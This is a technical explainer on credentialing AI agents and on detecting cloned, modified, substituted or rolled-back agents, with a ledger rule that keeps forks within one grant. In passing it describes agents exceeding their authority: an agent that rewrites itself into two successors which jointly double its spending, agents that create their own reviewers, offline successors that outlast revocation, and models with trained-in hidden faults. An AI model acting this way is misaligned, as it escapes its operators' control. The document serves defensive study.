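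Brooker and colleagues wrote an addition to Linux that lets a program mark parts of its memory to be erased when the virtual machine suspends. A random number generator that finds its stored state erased fetches a new seed. A program can also mark a private key, so that the snapshot never contains it, and fetch the key from a secure service after restoration. AWS's *Working with snapshots* recommends that customers of its current snapshot service create secrets and unique IDs after each machine starts, not while building the shared image. It also directs OpenSSL users to a version of that common cryptographic library that AWS has patched for snapshots.

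Container forks need separate arrangements because the virtual machine's identifier would not normally change when software copies a container inside the machine. Brooker and colleagues list containers among the cases this identifier does not cover. An operator who forks agents as Guo and colleagues do should find out what, if anything, causes the programs inside the container to reseed.

Deterministic signing computes k from the private key and the message instead of choosing it at random. *RFC 6979* (Pornin, 2013) describes how to do this and explains that the values of k must look random to anyone without the private key. Two copies that sign different orders then use different values of k, and two that sign the same order produce the same signature, which reveals nothing. Verifiers need no new software. The method protects only the signatures, so cloned machines can still repeat request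 IDs and the secrets that protect their connections.

Deterministic signing also helps some attackers who can get at the hardware. *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and Ruohomaa, 2025), a draft for the IRTF, an internet research body, recommends a compromise where attackers might measure a device's physical behaviour or deliberately cause errors in its calculations. The signer computes k from both the message and fresh randomness. If the randomness repeats after a fork, different messages still lead to different values of k. The draft expired in September 2025. Ristenpart and Yilek had already tested a similar method in their snapshot research, and it increased the median time for a DSA signature by 8% with 1024-bit keys and 3% with 2048-bit keys. With so small a slowdown, an operator who expects to copy running agents has little reason to leave k entirely to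 the random number generator.

### Detecting copies with counters

These remedies keep outsiders from calculating the key, but the copies still share it. A verifier may be able to detect the sharing if every signature includes a count. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard for security keys and passkeys (key pairs that people use to log in to websites), defines an optional counter. The device increases the counter at each login and includes the new value in the data it signs. The website stores the last value it received and checks that the next one is higher.

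Suppose somebody copies the invoice agent's key and counter when the count is 40. The original signs three payments, numbered 41, 42 and 43. When the copy signs its first payment, it also uses 41, and the payment service detects the conflict. Two copies that keep signing without coordinating their counts will eventually conflict like this.

W3C warns that a counter mismatch does not show whether the original or a clone performed the current operation. For example, a thief could set the stolen counter to 1,000 before signing. The payment service would accept that payment and then reject the real agent's next one, numbered 44, making the real agent look like the clone. A mismatch also does not prove that a clone exists, because the device may be faulty or two messages may have arrived out of order. An agent that sends many payments at once could easily cause false alarms this way.

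Counters also miss any payments the clone makes before the first conflict. If the company retired the original but forgot to revoke its certificate, the clone can continue the count indefinitely without a conflict. Copies that share a single counter will never conflict either, whether or not the company authorised them.

There is little evidence that signature counters help websites much. According to *Signature counters* (2023), a post on the security engineer's blog ImperialViolet, websites that check the counter treat a mismatch as a temporary error. That achieves nothing, since an attacker will increase the count and try again, and an honest user will assume there was a glitch and retry. The post recommends locking the account and investigating, but the engineer had never heard of a counter catching an attack. Passkeys that people synchronise between devices have no counters, because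 the devices would have to agree on one value. A company that lets several copies of an agent share a key would have the same difficulty.

In Ganesan's stricter design, the verifier revokes the credential if the count fails to rise. This stops both the clone and the original, so no one has to decide which is which. But it also lets anyone who has copied the key easily shut down the real agent.

### Keys that stay in the hardware

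Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator in November 2026 mainly to make copying an agent's keys impossible. The authenticator is a separate program, outside the agent's control, that uses keys held in secure hardware such as a laptop's security chip. The hardware generates each key and signs with it on request but never releases it. Each agent has a different key for each service.

To register the invoice agent, the payment service sends a fresh random number. The authenticator has the hardware create a key pair and returns an attestation tied to that number, which is signed evidence of how the hardware protects the key. The authenticator then shows a person a mandate, a plain-language description of what the agent may do, and the person approves it by signing it with a passkey. The payment service checks the attestation, the signature and the mandate, then stores the agent's public key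 as a credential it can revoke separately.

For each later payment, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate, increases the counter and signs. It can also ask the person to approve a risky payment on a phone. Ganesan grades the protection from level 0, a key held in software, to level 3, where the hardware isolates the agent's code as well as the key. The payment service could require at least level 2, a key in dedicated hardware, to reject keys that somebody could copy from a disk.

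Copying the agent's files or the laptop's memory no longer copies the key, and a duplicate on another computer can't use the laptop's chip directly. But several copies of the agent can still use the same device. Suppose the company starts two copies on the laptop and registers only one agent. The authenticator is meant to sign only for processes it launched, but it may have launched both. If so, it numbers all their payments in a single rising series, and the payment service receives what look like normal payments from one agent. A copy on another computer could also use the chip indirectly, by sending its requests through a process that the authenticator already accepts.

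Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature. The authenticator checks processes only in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so it is unclear how well the check would work against weaker attackers.

### Enrolling each copy under its own key

If every copy has its own key, the payment service can attribute each payment to one copy, and the company can revoke that copy's certificate without affecting the others. To enrol a copy, the operator first removes any key the copy inherited and gives it fresh randomness. The copy then generates a key pair and sends the public key to the issuer, with evidence that the owner has authorised another copy. The issuer signs a new certificate, ideally with a link to the original agent.

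The order of these steps matters because two copies that generate new keys from the same stored randomness may generate the same key. An issuer can catch this by refusing any public key it has already certified for another agent.

When a task moves from a laptop to the cloud, Ganesan's design leaves the laptop's key where it is and creates a new one in the cloud, under a child mandate that can't exceed the original. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that handles authority when a process forks. It gives the new process a new identity, drops permissions that have expired or that the issuer has revoked, and reserves the copy's budget out of its parent's. But it can do this only for forks that go through it. If an operator copies the whole container with software like TimeTravelContainer, the system that assigns identities is copied too.

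The infrastructure must also distinguish individual copies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a SPIFFE credential may identify only a machine or container. Two copies of the invoice agent in one container could therefore receive the same certificate.

Enrolment becomes burdensome when a company creates thousands of copies that each run for a few seconds. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each copy, a thousand approvals would take more than eight hours. Ganesan's child mandates avoid this by letting the person permit further delegation in the original mandate. The person then approves a type of copy without seeing each one, but every copy's key still needs its own attestation. Enrolment also adds delay. Even if it took only a tenth of a second, it would take 25 times as long as the fastest snapshot restoration that Brooker and colleagues report.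 A company that starts a thousand copies an hour also creates 24,000 certificates a day, and the records accumulate. Most of the certificates may expire within minutes, but an investigator may later need to know which copy had which key.

Not every copy needs a key. The copies in Guo and colleagues' experiments tried out changes to chip designs, which does not require permission to spend money. The company could let a thousand copies read invoices and enrol only the few that sign payment orders. It could also enrol a small pool of machines in advance, much as Lambda keeps some virtual machines ready for new requests.

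An issuer that enrols every copy can also limit the number of copies by counting the owner's unexpired certificates and refusing to sign another once the count reaches the limit. The limit has to apply to the owner, not to each account or agent, or the owner could open more accounts. In their work on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues mention a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using many fake accounts to stream computer-generated music.

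Ramil and colleagues worry about swarms of cloned agents that manipulate markets and escape bad reputations, but they reject a central registrar because agents can multiply at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. In their scheme, each agent creates an identifier from its own key pair. This makes enrolment easy, but one person can create as many identifiers as they like, so the scheme also ties an agent's actions to a responsible human. The number of identifiers is a poor guide to how many people are involved unless the verifier requires that link, and somebody has to check that the humans are real and distinct.

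The limit is tighter in practice when certificates last longer. Suppose an owner may have 20 certificates at a time, and each counts towards the limit until it expires after ten minutes. The owner can then enrol only two copies a minute on average, even if each copy finishes in five seconds. Ganesan's cloud credentials last for one task, so they would stop counting sooner, provided the issuer learns when the task has ended or can predict how long it will take.

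A limit on certificates restricts how many keys the owner's agents can sign with, but not how many copies the owner runs. A hundred copies could still take turns using 20 keys, or pass their decisions to one enrolled copy that signs for all of them. Requiring Ganesan's level 3 protection would make it harder for copies to share a key, because the hardware then isolates the agent's code along with the key. An enrolled copy could still take advice from the others.

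## Modification: when a changed agent needs a new credential

Enrolment ties a key to one instance of the invoice agent as it was when the issuer signed its certificate. A week later, the company may have reworded the prompt, added a tool and updated the code, and the agent may have stored several hundred notes about suppliers. The payment service will keep accepting the agent's signatures unless somebody can detect the changes and has a rule for deciding which ones matter.

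### What changes, and how often

Weights stay fixed until somebody retrains, merges or replaces the model. An administrator might change the agent's permissions a few times a year, while engineers might edit the prompt and the surrounding code every week. The agent's memory can change each time it processes an invoice.

Tools are harder to track, because many agents fetch their list of available tools from outside servers while they run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting changes in an agent's tools tool-set drift. An agent that a manager approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code. The paper cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories.

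A model receives its tool descriptions and the text of an invoice as one sequence of word fragments. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, argues that the software around the model should still treat them differently. A change to the agent's tools should need fresh approval, because tools determine what the agent can do and seldom change. Conversations and memory affect what the agent chooses to do, but they change constantly, so they should be logged instead. The company then doesn't have to replace the certificate after every invoice. However, Zhou's certificate does not cover memory, where a false note about a supplier's new bank account can misdirect a payment just as a malicious tool can.

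### Computing a manifest

To make a manifest, software lists the agent's parts, computes a digest of each one, and then computes a single digest of the whole list. For an agent's tools, Zhou's formula amounts to

H = SHA-256(canonical(list of (name, version, code digest, permissions)))

SHA-256 is a standard method for computing digests. "Canonical" means that the software first writes the list in one agreed form. If somebody changes one character in the payment tool's code, that tool's digest changes, and so does H. A different H shows only that something has changed, so an engineer has to compare the entries to find out what.

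The agreed form matters because two computers can write the same list differently. One might order the tools differently or use Windows line endings, which would change H even though the agent had not changed. In *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the software sorts the tools by name and removes blank lines and trailing spaces from the prompt. According to the draft, mismatches most often occur because the two sides did not clean up the prompt in the same way.

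The issuer binds the manifest to a credential by including H among the fields it signs. Later, software recomputes H from the agent's current parts and compares it with the signed value. In Zhou's design, the verifier makes this comparison at each request, while in Goswami's, the issuer makes it whenever the agent asks for a new short-lived token.

### Capability-bound certificates

Zhou extends the ordinary X.509 certificate. Besides the usual names, public key, dates and signature, the new certificate contains:

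- the model's provider, name and version
- the manifest of tools
- limits on the agent's authority, including the most sensitive class of credential it may use, how far it may delegate, which models it may run on and how many requests it may make
- a statement of how closely somebody could reproduce the agent's outputs by running it again

There is no field for the system prompt, so the company could rewrite the invoice agent's instructions completely and keep the certificate.

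Before granting access, the verifier follows the chain of certificates back to an issuer it trusts and confirms that each delegation narrowed the limits. It then compares the current tool manifest with the signed one, and checks that the agent's limits allow the request and that nobody has revoked the certificate. On a laptop, checking the chain of signatures took about 97 microseconds, and computing the manifest took 5 microseconds for ten tools and 52 for a hundred.

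A verifier in another company might see more than the operator wants to reveal, such as which tools the agent uses. Zhou offers a variant in which the agent proves that its certificate meets a condition without disclosing the other fields. Checking that proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long but still short compared with a typical tool call.

Zhou tested the full system, which also keeps signed logs and can rerun the model to check its work, on a group of five agents that did research using Claude models. The seven attacks included adding a tool, replacing a tool's code under the same name, and running Claude Haiku 4.5 when the certificate specified Claude Sonnet 4. The system detected all seven, while ordinary OAuth tokens detected none. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, which included 630 tool calls, and added about 10 milliseconds to a task that took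 a minute. Zhou chose the attacks to match the system's own requirements, so the comparison mostly confirms that OAuth was not designed to check tools. Nine further attacks were automated tests of the program's logic, which Zhou acknowledges do not measure resistance to real attackers.

Zhou considers the overhead of re-signing negligible. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds. But Zhou's rules also require a person or organisation to re-authorise the agent after every change. If each review took ten minutes, one agent would need about 87 hours of review a year. Zhou suggests letting an entry accept a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool, and renewing short-lived certificates automatically. Both save work by removing a review, and the first would also let through a malicious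 version 2.3.

For a closed-source tool, the manifest can include only a digest of the public description, because the company has no access to the code. The supplier can change how the tool works without changing that digest.

### Following one changed tool

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) takes a similar approach with access tokens. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens. The extended token contains the agent's ID and public key, its permissions, its current step in the task, the chain of agents that delegated the work, and an "agent checksum". The checksum is a digest of the prompt, the tools and settings such as the model's name. Zhou's manifest does not cover the prompt.

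Suppose the invoice agent has a payment tool that accepts an invoice number and an amount, and always pays the bank account on file. Engineers add a third input, which lets the agent choose the account. Under the 2026 draft, the following happens:

1. The agent requests a token. A small library that runs alongside it, called the shim, computes the checksum of the current configuration and sends it with the agent's ID.
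2. The issuer compares this with the latest checksum registered under that ID. They differ, so it refuses the request with the error "agent_checksum_mismatch". It should also log the event, since the cause might be tampering.
3. The engineers submit the new configuration under the same ID. The issuer recomputes the checksum, confirms that it differs from the previous one and stores it as version 2.
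4. The agent requests a token again. The checksums now match, and after checking that the agent may perform this step of the task, the issuer signs a token that lasts about 300 seconds.

A token issued just before the change may work for up to five minutes afterwards, because the draft allows but doesn't require the issuer to invalidate earlier tokens. The third step is the natural point for someone to ask whether the agent should be able to choose bank accounts, but the draft lets the company's deployment software register changes automatically. An attacker who can slip a change into that software can therefore get it registered too.

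The result also depends on how much of each tool the checksum covers. By default it covers only the name, description and inputs. If the engineers had left the inputs alone and rewritten the code to pay a different account, the agent would still have received its token. An optional "deep" setting adds the tool's source code, after removing comments and formatting. In the draft's example, changing `x + 1` to `x + 2` alters the checksum but adding a comment does not. Even this setting covers only the tool's own function, so a change in a library that the function calls would not alter the checksum.

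To prevent impersonation, the draft tells issuers to reject any checksum already in the registry. As written, this rule does little against copies, because the agent's ID is an input to the checksum and the same configuration registered under another ID gets a different checksum. The rule might also stop the company from going back to an earlier prompt if the issuer has kept the old registration.

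Goswami tested the design on four agents that find and repair vulnerable software, running the same attacks first with ordinary tokens and then with the new ones. The 2025 paper reports that the new tokens blocked every attack request and added less than two milliseconds, but the full results are left for a later publication. Without the number of attempts or the rate of false alarms, it is hard to judge how the system would perform elsewhere. The 2026 draft reports that issuing a token takes about 4.3% longer.

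Goswami also describes an unsolved problem with prompts. Most prompts are templates with gaps that the agent fills in as it runs, for example with text from an invoice. The checksum covers the template. Goswami's software tries to distinguish ordinary text in the gaps from injected instructions, but Goswami has not yet tested it in a range of real situations.

### Attestation and sealed keys

In Goswami's design, the shim that reports the agent's checksum runs on the same machine as the agent. Someone who controls that machine can alter the agent and make the shim send the old checksum, which is not a secret. Goswami therefore includes optional hardware attestation of the software.

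A common way to do this uses a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. As the machine starts, each program computes the digest of the next program before running it and sends the digest to the chip. The chip combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = digest of (old value joined to the next program's digest)

Software cannot set such a register to a value of its choice, and only a restart resets it. The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. When the issuer sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it together with the register's value. The issuer then checks whether the value matches what approved software would produce.

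The company can also seal the agent's private key, which means encrypting it so that the chip will decrypt it only while the register holds a particular value. If a thief starts the machine with altered software, the register holds a different value and the chip won't decrypt the key.

A legitimate update has the same effect. Suppose the company seals the invoice agent's key to release 1 of its software and then installs release 2, which fixes a security flaw. After the restart the register has a new value, so the chip does not release the key. The agent can't pay anyone or use the old key to sign a request for a new certificate. Unless the company has planned for this, somebody has to repeat the original identity check.

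As a precaution, the company can calculate release 2's value and seal a second copy of the key to it while release 1 is still running. This fails if another part of the sequence, such as the machine's firmware, changes at the same time. Alternatively, the company can have the chip accept any value that its release team has signed. The agent can then still unlock its key after an update, but anyone who steals the team's signing key can approve malicious software and unlock the agent's key. The chip will also accept old releases with known flaws unless it checks a version counter.

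The company can avoid the problem by having release 2 generate its own key instead of carrying over the old one. Release 2 sends the issuer an attestation, and the issuer certifies the new key because it recognises the software. This suits short-lived certificates, which the agent has to replace often anyway. Payments stop if the issuer is unavailable during an update, so the old release may need to keep running until the new one has its certificate.

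This kind of attestation covers what the machine loaded, but an agent can change a great deal afterwards. Zhou points out that an attested agent can still acquire new tools unnoticed. If the invoice agent sends its questions to a model on another company's computers, attestation of the agent's own machine does not cover that model, and Zhou notes that most services offering models this way lack the hardware support needed for attestation.

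### Four rules for deciding which changes count

The strictest rule requires a new credential after any change. A second rule requires one only after a change to a part on a list, and Zhou and Goswami each use a different list. The company could instead require a new credential only when a change widens the agent's permissions, or only when it alters the agent's behaviour in tests. The table applies each rule to four changes: correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, adding a tool that pays by a new route, replacing the model, and altering a stored note about a supplier.

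| Rule | Spelling correction | New payment tool | New model | Altered memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | New credential | New credential | New credential | New credential after every note |
| Listed changes only | New credential under Goswami's list; none under Zhou's | New credential | New credential | None, as neither list includes memory |
| Wider permissions | None | New credential | None, if the permissions stay the same | None |
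| Altered test results | None, if the results stay the same | New credential only if a test uses the tool | New credential if the results change | New credential only if somebody repeats the tests and the results change |

Requiring a new credential after any change is simple to automate and requires no judgement, but it produces so many requests that reviewers may start approving them unread. Zhu and Wang test such an exact-match rule in their work on replacing agents. Requiring a new credential only when listed parts change reduces the number of requests, but somebody has to choose the list, and an attacker who knows it can target whatever it omits.

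*Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording which policies an agent has agreed to follow, lets the service that the agent contacts decide when a changed agent must consent again. Each record includes a digest of the agent's model, tools and reasoning settings. A financial service might require fresh consent whenever that digest changes, while a low-risk service might require it only when the version number changes. The payment service has good reason to be strict, but it would then depend on the company to limit trivial edits.

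A rule that requires a new credential when an agent's permissions widen focuses reviewers on changes that let the agent do something new. An issuer could check for this fairly mechanically by comparing the limits on the old and new versions, just as Zhou has the verifier confirm that a delegated agent's limits are no looser than its parent's. The rule misses a new model that has the same permissions but poorer judgement about forged invoices. It also has little effect on an agent that can run any code it writes, since its formal permissions already allow almost everything the machine can do.

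Testing behaviour comes closest to what the company cares about, but tests can easily miss rare failures. If a changed agent would mishandle a fraction p of invoices, it will pass tests on n randomly chosen invoices with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 200 passes, the company can be 99% confident only that p is below about 2.3%. Zhou derives this bound for comparing models. At 10,000 invoices a year, it allows up to about 230 mistakes. The calculation also assumes that future invoices resemble the tests. An attacker who wants the agent to misbehave only for one supplier can keep p close to zero.

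Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, propose revoking a credential when a task ends or when somebody cancels it, removes a tool, or changes the prompt or model. They would also revoke it after a credential leak, memory poisoning, a detected prompt injection or an abnormal pattern of requests. They would require fresh approval or narrower permissions when an agent gains a new tool, a tool's inputs change, or the agent delegates to another agent. Some of these events leave every file unchanged, so a manifest could not reveal them. The review does not measure how often each event would occur.

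They also distinguish four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension is useful when the company does not yet know whether a change matters. For the invoice agent, the issuer could re-sign automatically after a spelling correction and require the finance director's approval for a new payment tool. If the agent's model were replaced, its permission to spend would be suspended until the agent passed the tests. The company could let the agent add ordinary notes freely but require a second source before it acts on a change of bank account. This check belongs in the payment process, because a new certificate would not correct the false note.

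### Detecting a substituted model

An agent's behaviour can change even when its manifest doesn't. The agent reads new invoices every day, and many models give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise random variation. If another company hosts the model, the manifest can include only the model's name and version, not a digest of its weights. The host could replace the weights under the same name, and the manifest would still match.

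A verifier can check for a substituted model by replaying the agent's work. It records a question and the settings, runs the declared model on them again, and compares the two answers. Zhou tested how well this works on nine models from seven companies, using 5,400 requests at temperature zero. One measure, the proportion of positions at which two answers have the same character, averaged 0.538 when the answers came from the same model and 0.114 when they came from different models.

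The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always repeated itself, scoring 0.987, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.617, DeepSeek V3 0.225 and Kimi K2.5 0.169. The measure is also fragile because one extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it. A model that rewords the same correct answer can therefore look like a different model.

Measuring vocabulary overlap worked slightly better. Zhou reports a Youden's J of 0.592 at the best threshold. This statistic is one minus the sum of the share of substitutions missed and the share of genuine answers wrongly flagged, so the two error rates add up to about 41%. If they were equal, each would be about 20%, which is far too high for blocking payments based on one answer.

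Asking more questions helps only if the verifier sets a sensible threshold for how many failures trigger an alarm. Suppose a genuine model fails 20% of comparisons, a substitute fails 80%, and the results are independent. If the verifier asks 25 questions and raises an alarm after any single failure, it would wrongly flag the genuine model more than 99% of the time. Raising an alarm only when more than half the comparisons fail would almost never flag the genuine model and would still catch nearly every substitute. A model as variable as Kimi K2.5 would need its own threshold, and might vary too much for the method to work.

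In a second experiment, Zhou trained hidden faults into three small open models and tried to detect the altered versions by replay. With ten questions, the method caught 99.1% of them on average and at least 90% in each of 357 set-ups. The reported results give no matching rate of false alarms, so the apparent improvement over the first experiment is hard to judge. The altered models were also unusually easy to spot, because their answers matched the originals at only 5.7% of positions, about half the average for unrelated models in the first experiment. The training evidently changed the models' general style as well as adding the fault. Zhou acknowledges that subtler methods might escape detection.

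Replay can also miss a change that the host itself makes to the model. If the company sends its old questions to the same service, the new model answers both the original request and the replay, so the answers may agree. To notice the change, the company has to keep answers from when it approved the model. Even then, new hardware at the host can alter the wording of answers while the weights stay the same, and a dishonest host that recognises the test questions can use the original model for those questions only.

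A company that runs the model itself is better placed because it can compute a digest of the weights and fix the settings that affect randomness. Zhou cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which more than 98% of the tokens matched when a model regenerated its output with fixed settings. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a particular model produced an answer, but Zhou says one such system takes about 120 seconds per proof for a seven-billion-parameter model. The company might accept that delay for an occasional large payment, but not for a backlog of small invoices.

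### Testing whether an agent keeps its identity

One candidate test for deciding when an agent needs a new credential is whether it still acts as the same agent. In September, Zhao and Zhao (2026) introduced a benchmark for this, PAI-Bench, in *Identity Is More Than Recall*. They give an agent a written identity that includes its name, predecessor, mission, values and the rules for changing any of these. Then they ask it 32 sets of questions. Some ask for a single fact, some ask for a self-description, and some present a decision that should depend on the agent's values. The benchmark also checks whether the agent accepts a change of identity marked as coming from the system and rejects one that comes from a user.

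Three versions of GPT-5.6 were given 16 invented identities and produced 1,536 responses. The agents named their predecessor in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one of 48 when asked to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from. They gave their own full name in 14 of those descriptions. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicitly asking for each item raised the number of answers containing all three required names from none to seven. The agents had the information, but whether they used it depended largely on how the question was worded.

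Zhao and Zhao make clear that PAI-Bench does not test cryptographic identity, and an impostor with the same identity file could presumably score as well as the real agent. The experiments also compare separate installations rather than following one agent through an update. A good score therefore does not justify certifying a key. At most, a lower score after a change of model could prompt the company to suspend the agent's permissions and investigate.

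Even that use would need care, because another AI model grades the answers. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra graded the same responses, the scores Claude gave were 12.5 percentage points lower on average. If the company set a pass mark of 80%, the same agent could score 85% with one grader and fail with the other. The company would have to use the same grader before and after each update, and retest the old version of the agent whenever the grader changed.

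## Replacement, forking and rollback without multiplying authority

A company can review every changed agent correctly and still lose control of what its agents can spend together. In Zhu and Wang's counterexample on replacing agents, an agent rewrites its own code and produces two modified versions. A reviewer finds the changes in each harmless and lets both inherit the original's permission. As with the two copies of the invoice agent, they can now spend 200 units together instead of 100, and two agents are running where the company allowed one. The result would be the same if engineers had made the changes.

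*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a rule for reviewing a single agent as it changes. When a user grants permissions, the system fixes a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under the grant and lists the kinds of change the grant can survive. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent requests no new permissions. Below the ceiling, the agent's active permissions can shrink freely and can grow with suitable evidence, such as passed tests. No evidence can raise the ceiling, because the agent may have produced the evidence itself. But the rule does not add up what two successors spend when each stays below the same ceiling. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they have not solved how to manage authority shared by a population of agents or revocation across generations.

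### Other ways to exceed a grant

Permissions can add up when agents work together. Suppose one successor of the invoice agent may read confidential contracts and another may send email outside the company. The company has not allowed either of them to send contracts to outsiders, but together they can if the first passes a contract to the second.

Revoking an agent's permission can leave its descendants' permissions in place. For example, the company might revoke the original agent's permission while a successor is running on a disconnected laptop with a stored copy of its own authorisation. When the laptop reconnects, a service that checks only the successor's record will accept the successor and any agents it has created in the meantime.

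If the company activates the new version and then retires the old one in a separate step, a crash between the steps leaves both versions able to pay. Retiring the old version first avoids this overlap, but a crash may then leave the company without a working agent.

An operator who restores an earlier version of an agent may also restore an authorisation record from before the agent spent anything, or from before the company revoked its authorisation. An agent that needs outside approval for a change can also create its own reviewers and give them different names.

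### A new identifier for each version

Zhu and Wang treat each registered version of an agent as a separate generation with its own identifier and its own period of authority. In simplified form, the identifier is a digest:

generation ID = H(population, grant, sequence number, parent, lineage, manifest digest)

H is the digest function, and the population is the group of related agents that the ledger accounts for together. The grant, which Zhu and Wang call the root grant, is the permission that gives these agents their authority. The ledger gives each generation a sequence number and never reuses it. The parent is the generation whose authority the new one takes over. Each generation has at most one parent, so the protocol cannot handle mergers. The lineage is a set with one entry for the grant, one for each ancestor and one for the generation itself.

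Two installations of identical files get different identifiers because their sequence numbers differ. A restored version also gets a new identifier, even if all its files match those of a version that ran last month.

The prototype's manifest has eight entries, covering the code, the route to the model, the agent's skills, its memory rules, the software that interprets its policies, the settings that enforce them, the path its actions take to the checks, and the name of whoever proposed the version. The prompt has no entry of its own, so a company that wanted to detect changes to it would have to add one.

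Since anyone can copy an identifier, each generation would still need its own key and certificate to prove that it sent an order.

### One step from the old version to the new

The ledger, a database outside the agents' control, records each generation's parent, permissions, spending and state. Agents can take protected actions, such as making payments, only through a program called a broker. Before allowing a payment, the broker confirms in the ledger that the generation is active, that nobody has revoked it or any of its ancestors, that its permissions cover the payment, and that its remaining balance is large enough. The broker deducts the payment from the balance in the same database transaction as these checks.

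A replacement works as follows:

1. The company registers the new version as a proposal. It cannot pay anyone yet.
2. An independent reviewer approves it.
3. The ledger reserves some or all of the old version's remaining balance for the new one. While the reservation lasts, the ledger rejects new payments by the old version, so the reserved money cannot disappear.
4. In a single transaction, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one.

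A database transaction takes effect completely or not at all. If the ledger crashes before the fourth step is complete, the old version stays registered, and if it crashes afterwards, the new version is registered. The ledger also places every payment request either before or after the handover, so each payment uses only one version's authority. A payment that the ledger accepted just before the handover may reach the bank afterwards, but it still counts as the old version's spending.

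For a fork, the ledger checks all the children together, then retires the parent and activates the children in one transaction. Because the parent never stays active, a company that wants to run the original alongside a copy has to register the original again as one of the children, with a new identifier and a share of the balance.

To prevent self-approval, the ledger uses a fixed list of who controls each reviewer and each proposer. An approval counts only if the reviewer and the proposer have different controllers. If one organisation controls an agent and ten reviewers, none of the ten can approve changes the agent proposes.

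### Past spending plus active balances

The central rule is that past spending plus all active balances must not exceed the grant. In symbols:

C + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ G

C is the total that all generations under the grant have spent, including generations the ledger has since retired. Each b is the remaining balance of one active generation, and G is the size of the grant.

Suppose the invoice agent has spent 25 of its 100 units when the company forks it into agents A and B. Together, A and B can receive at most the remaining 75 units. The table shows the account through this fork and some later events.

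| Event | Past spending | Active balances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company grants 100 units | 0 | Original: 100 | 100 |
| The original spends 25 | 25 | Original: 75 | 100 |
| The company forks it into A and B | 25 | A: 45, B: 30 | 100 |
| A spends 15 | 40 | A: 30, B: 30 | 100 |
| The company replaces A with A2 and gives it 20 | 40 | A2: 20, B: 30 | 90 |
| The company revokes B | 40 | A2: 20 | 60 |

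If each child had instead inherited the parent's whole remaining balance, the total after the fork would have been 25 + 75 + 75 = 175.

We can prove that the total of past spending and active balances never exceeds the grant by checking each kind of event. A payment of 15 adds 15 to past spending and takes 15 from an active balance, so the total stays the same. A fork or replacement removes one balance and adds new ones that sum to no more than the old one. Revocation only removes balances. Since the total starts at or below the grant and no event raises it, it never exceeds the grant, however many generations descend from the original.

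The rule can leave money unused. When the company gave A2 only 20 of A's 30 units, it lost the other 10 for the rest of the grant, because later versions cannot receive more than their parents had left. The protocol also has no step for moving units between siblings, so if A2 ran out while B had 30 units to spare, A2 could not use them.

A permission such as "may pay suppliers" does not run out when an agent uses it, so the ledger has to control how many agents have it. In Zhu and Wang's general model, a grant limits how many agents can have a given permission at once. The prototype is stricter and never lets two active generations have the same permission. To split the invoices between A and B, a company using the prototype would have to define separate permissions, perhaps one for domestic suppliers and one for foreign suppliers.

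Recombined permissions are harder to control. In the general model, the broker checks a complete action, including where the data came from and where it is going, and a single generation must have permission for all of it. An agent that may send only ordinary email could not send out a contract that another agent had read. This works only if the broker can identify the text as coming from a contract. If the reading agent paraphrases the contract in a message to the sending agent, the broker may treat the resulting email as ordinary. The prototype uses simple action labels instead of these fuller descriptions.

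### Revoking an ancestor

When the ledger retires a generation after a normal handover, its descendants keep working. Revoking a generation instead adds its lineage entry to a permanent list of revoked entries, and the broker rejects any generation whose lineage contains an entry on that list.

In the example, A2's lineage contains the grant, the original, A and A2. Revoking A therefore blocks A2 but does not affect B, while revoking the original blocks both A2 and B. Nobody has to find the descendants first. A successor that has been offline for a month is still running and may have created further agents, but the broker will reject the next payment any of them attempts. A revoked agent cannot get its descendants unblocked by inserting extra generations, because every child's lineage includes all of its parent's entries.

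The ledger can refuse requests that arrive after a revocation, but it cannot recall a request it has already accepted and passed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that places a message in another company's queue and reserves something there. The controller then cancels the task, revokes its token and confirms that the local program has stopped, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the purchase. In three of the paper's test runs, the controller only cancelled the task or only retired the grant, and an action scheduled earlier still went through. In two runs that also installed a block at the point where the action took effect, the action did not go through.

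Stopping the remote worker altogether might go too far, because it may also be serving another department under a separate grant. Zhu and Wang let that work continue if the other grant alone is sufficient and the system records the switch to it. Without these conditions, the worker could keep using the revoked department's authority under the other department's name.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

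Rewinding an agent is now routine. LangGraph, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Agent Development Kit all let an operator return an agent to an earlier point and try again. There is little research on the risks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism, and it warns that recovery can restore a revoked permission.

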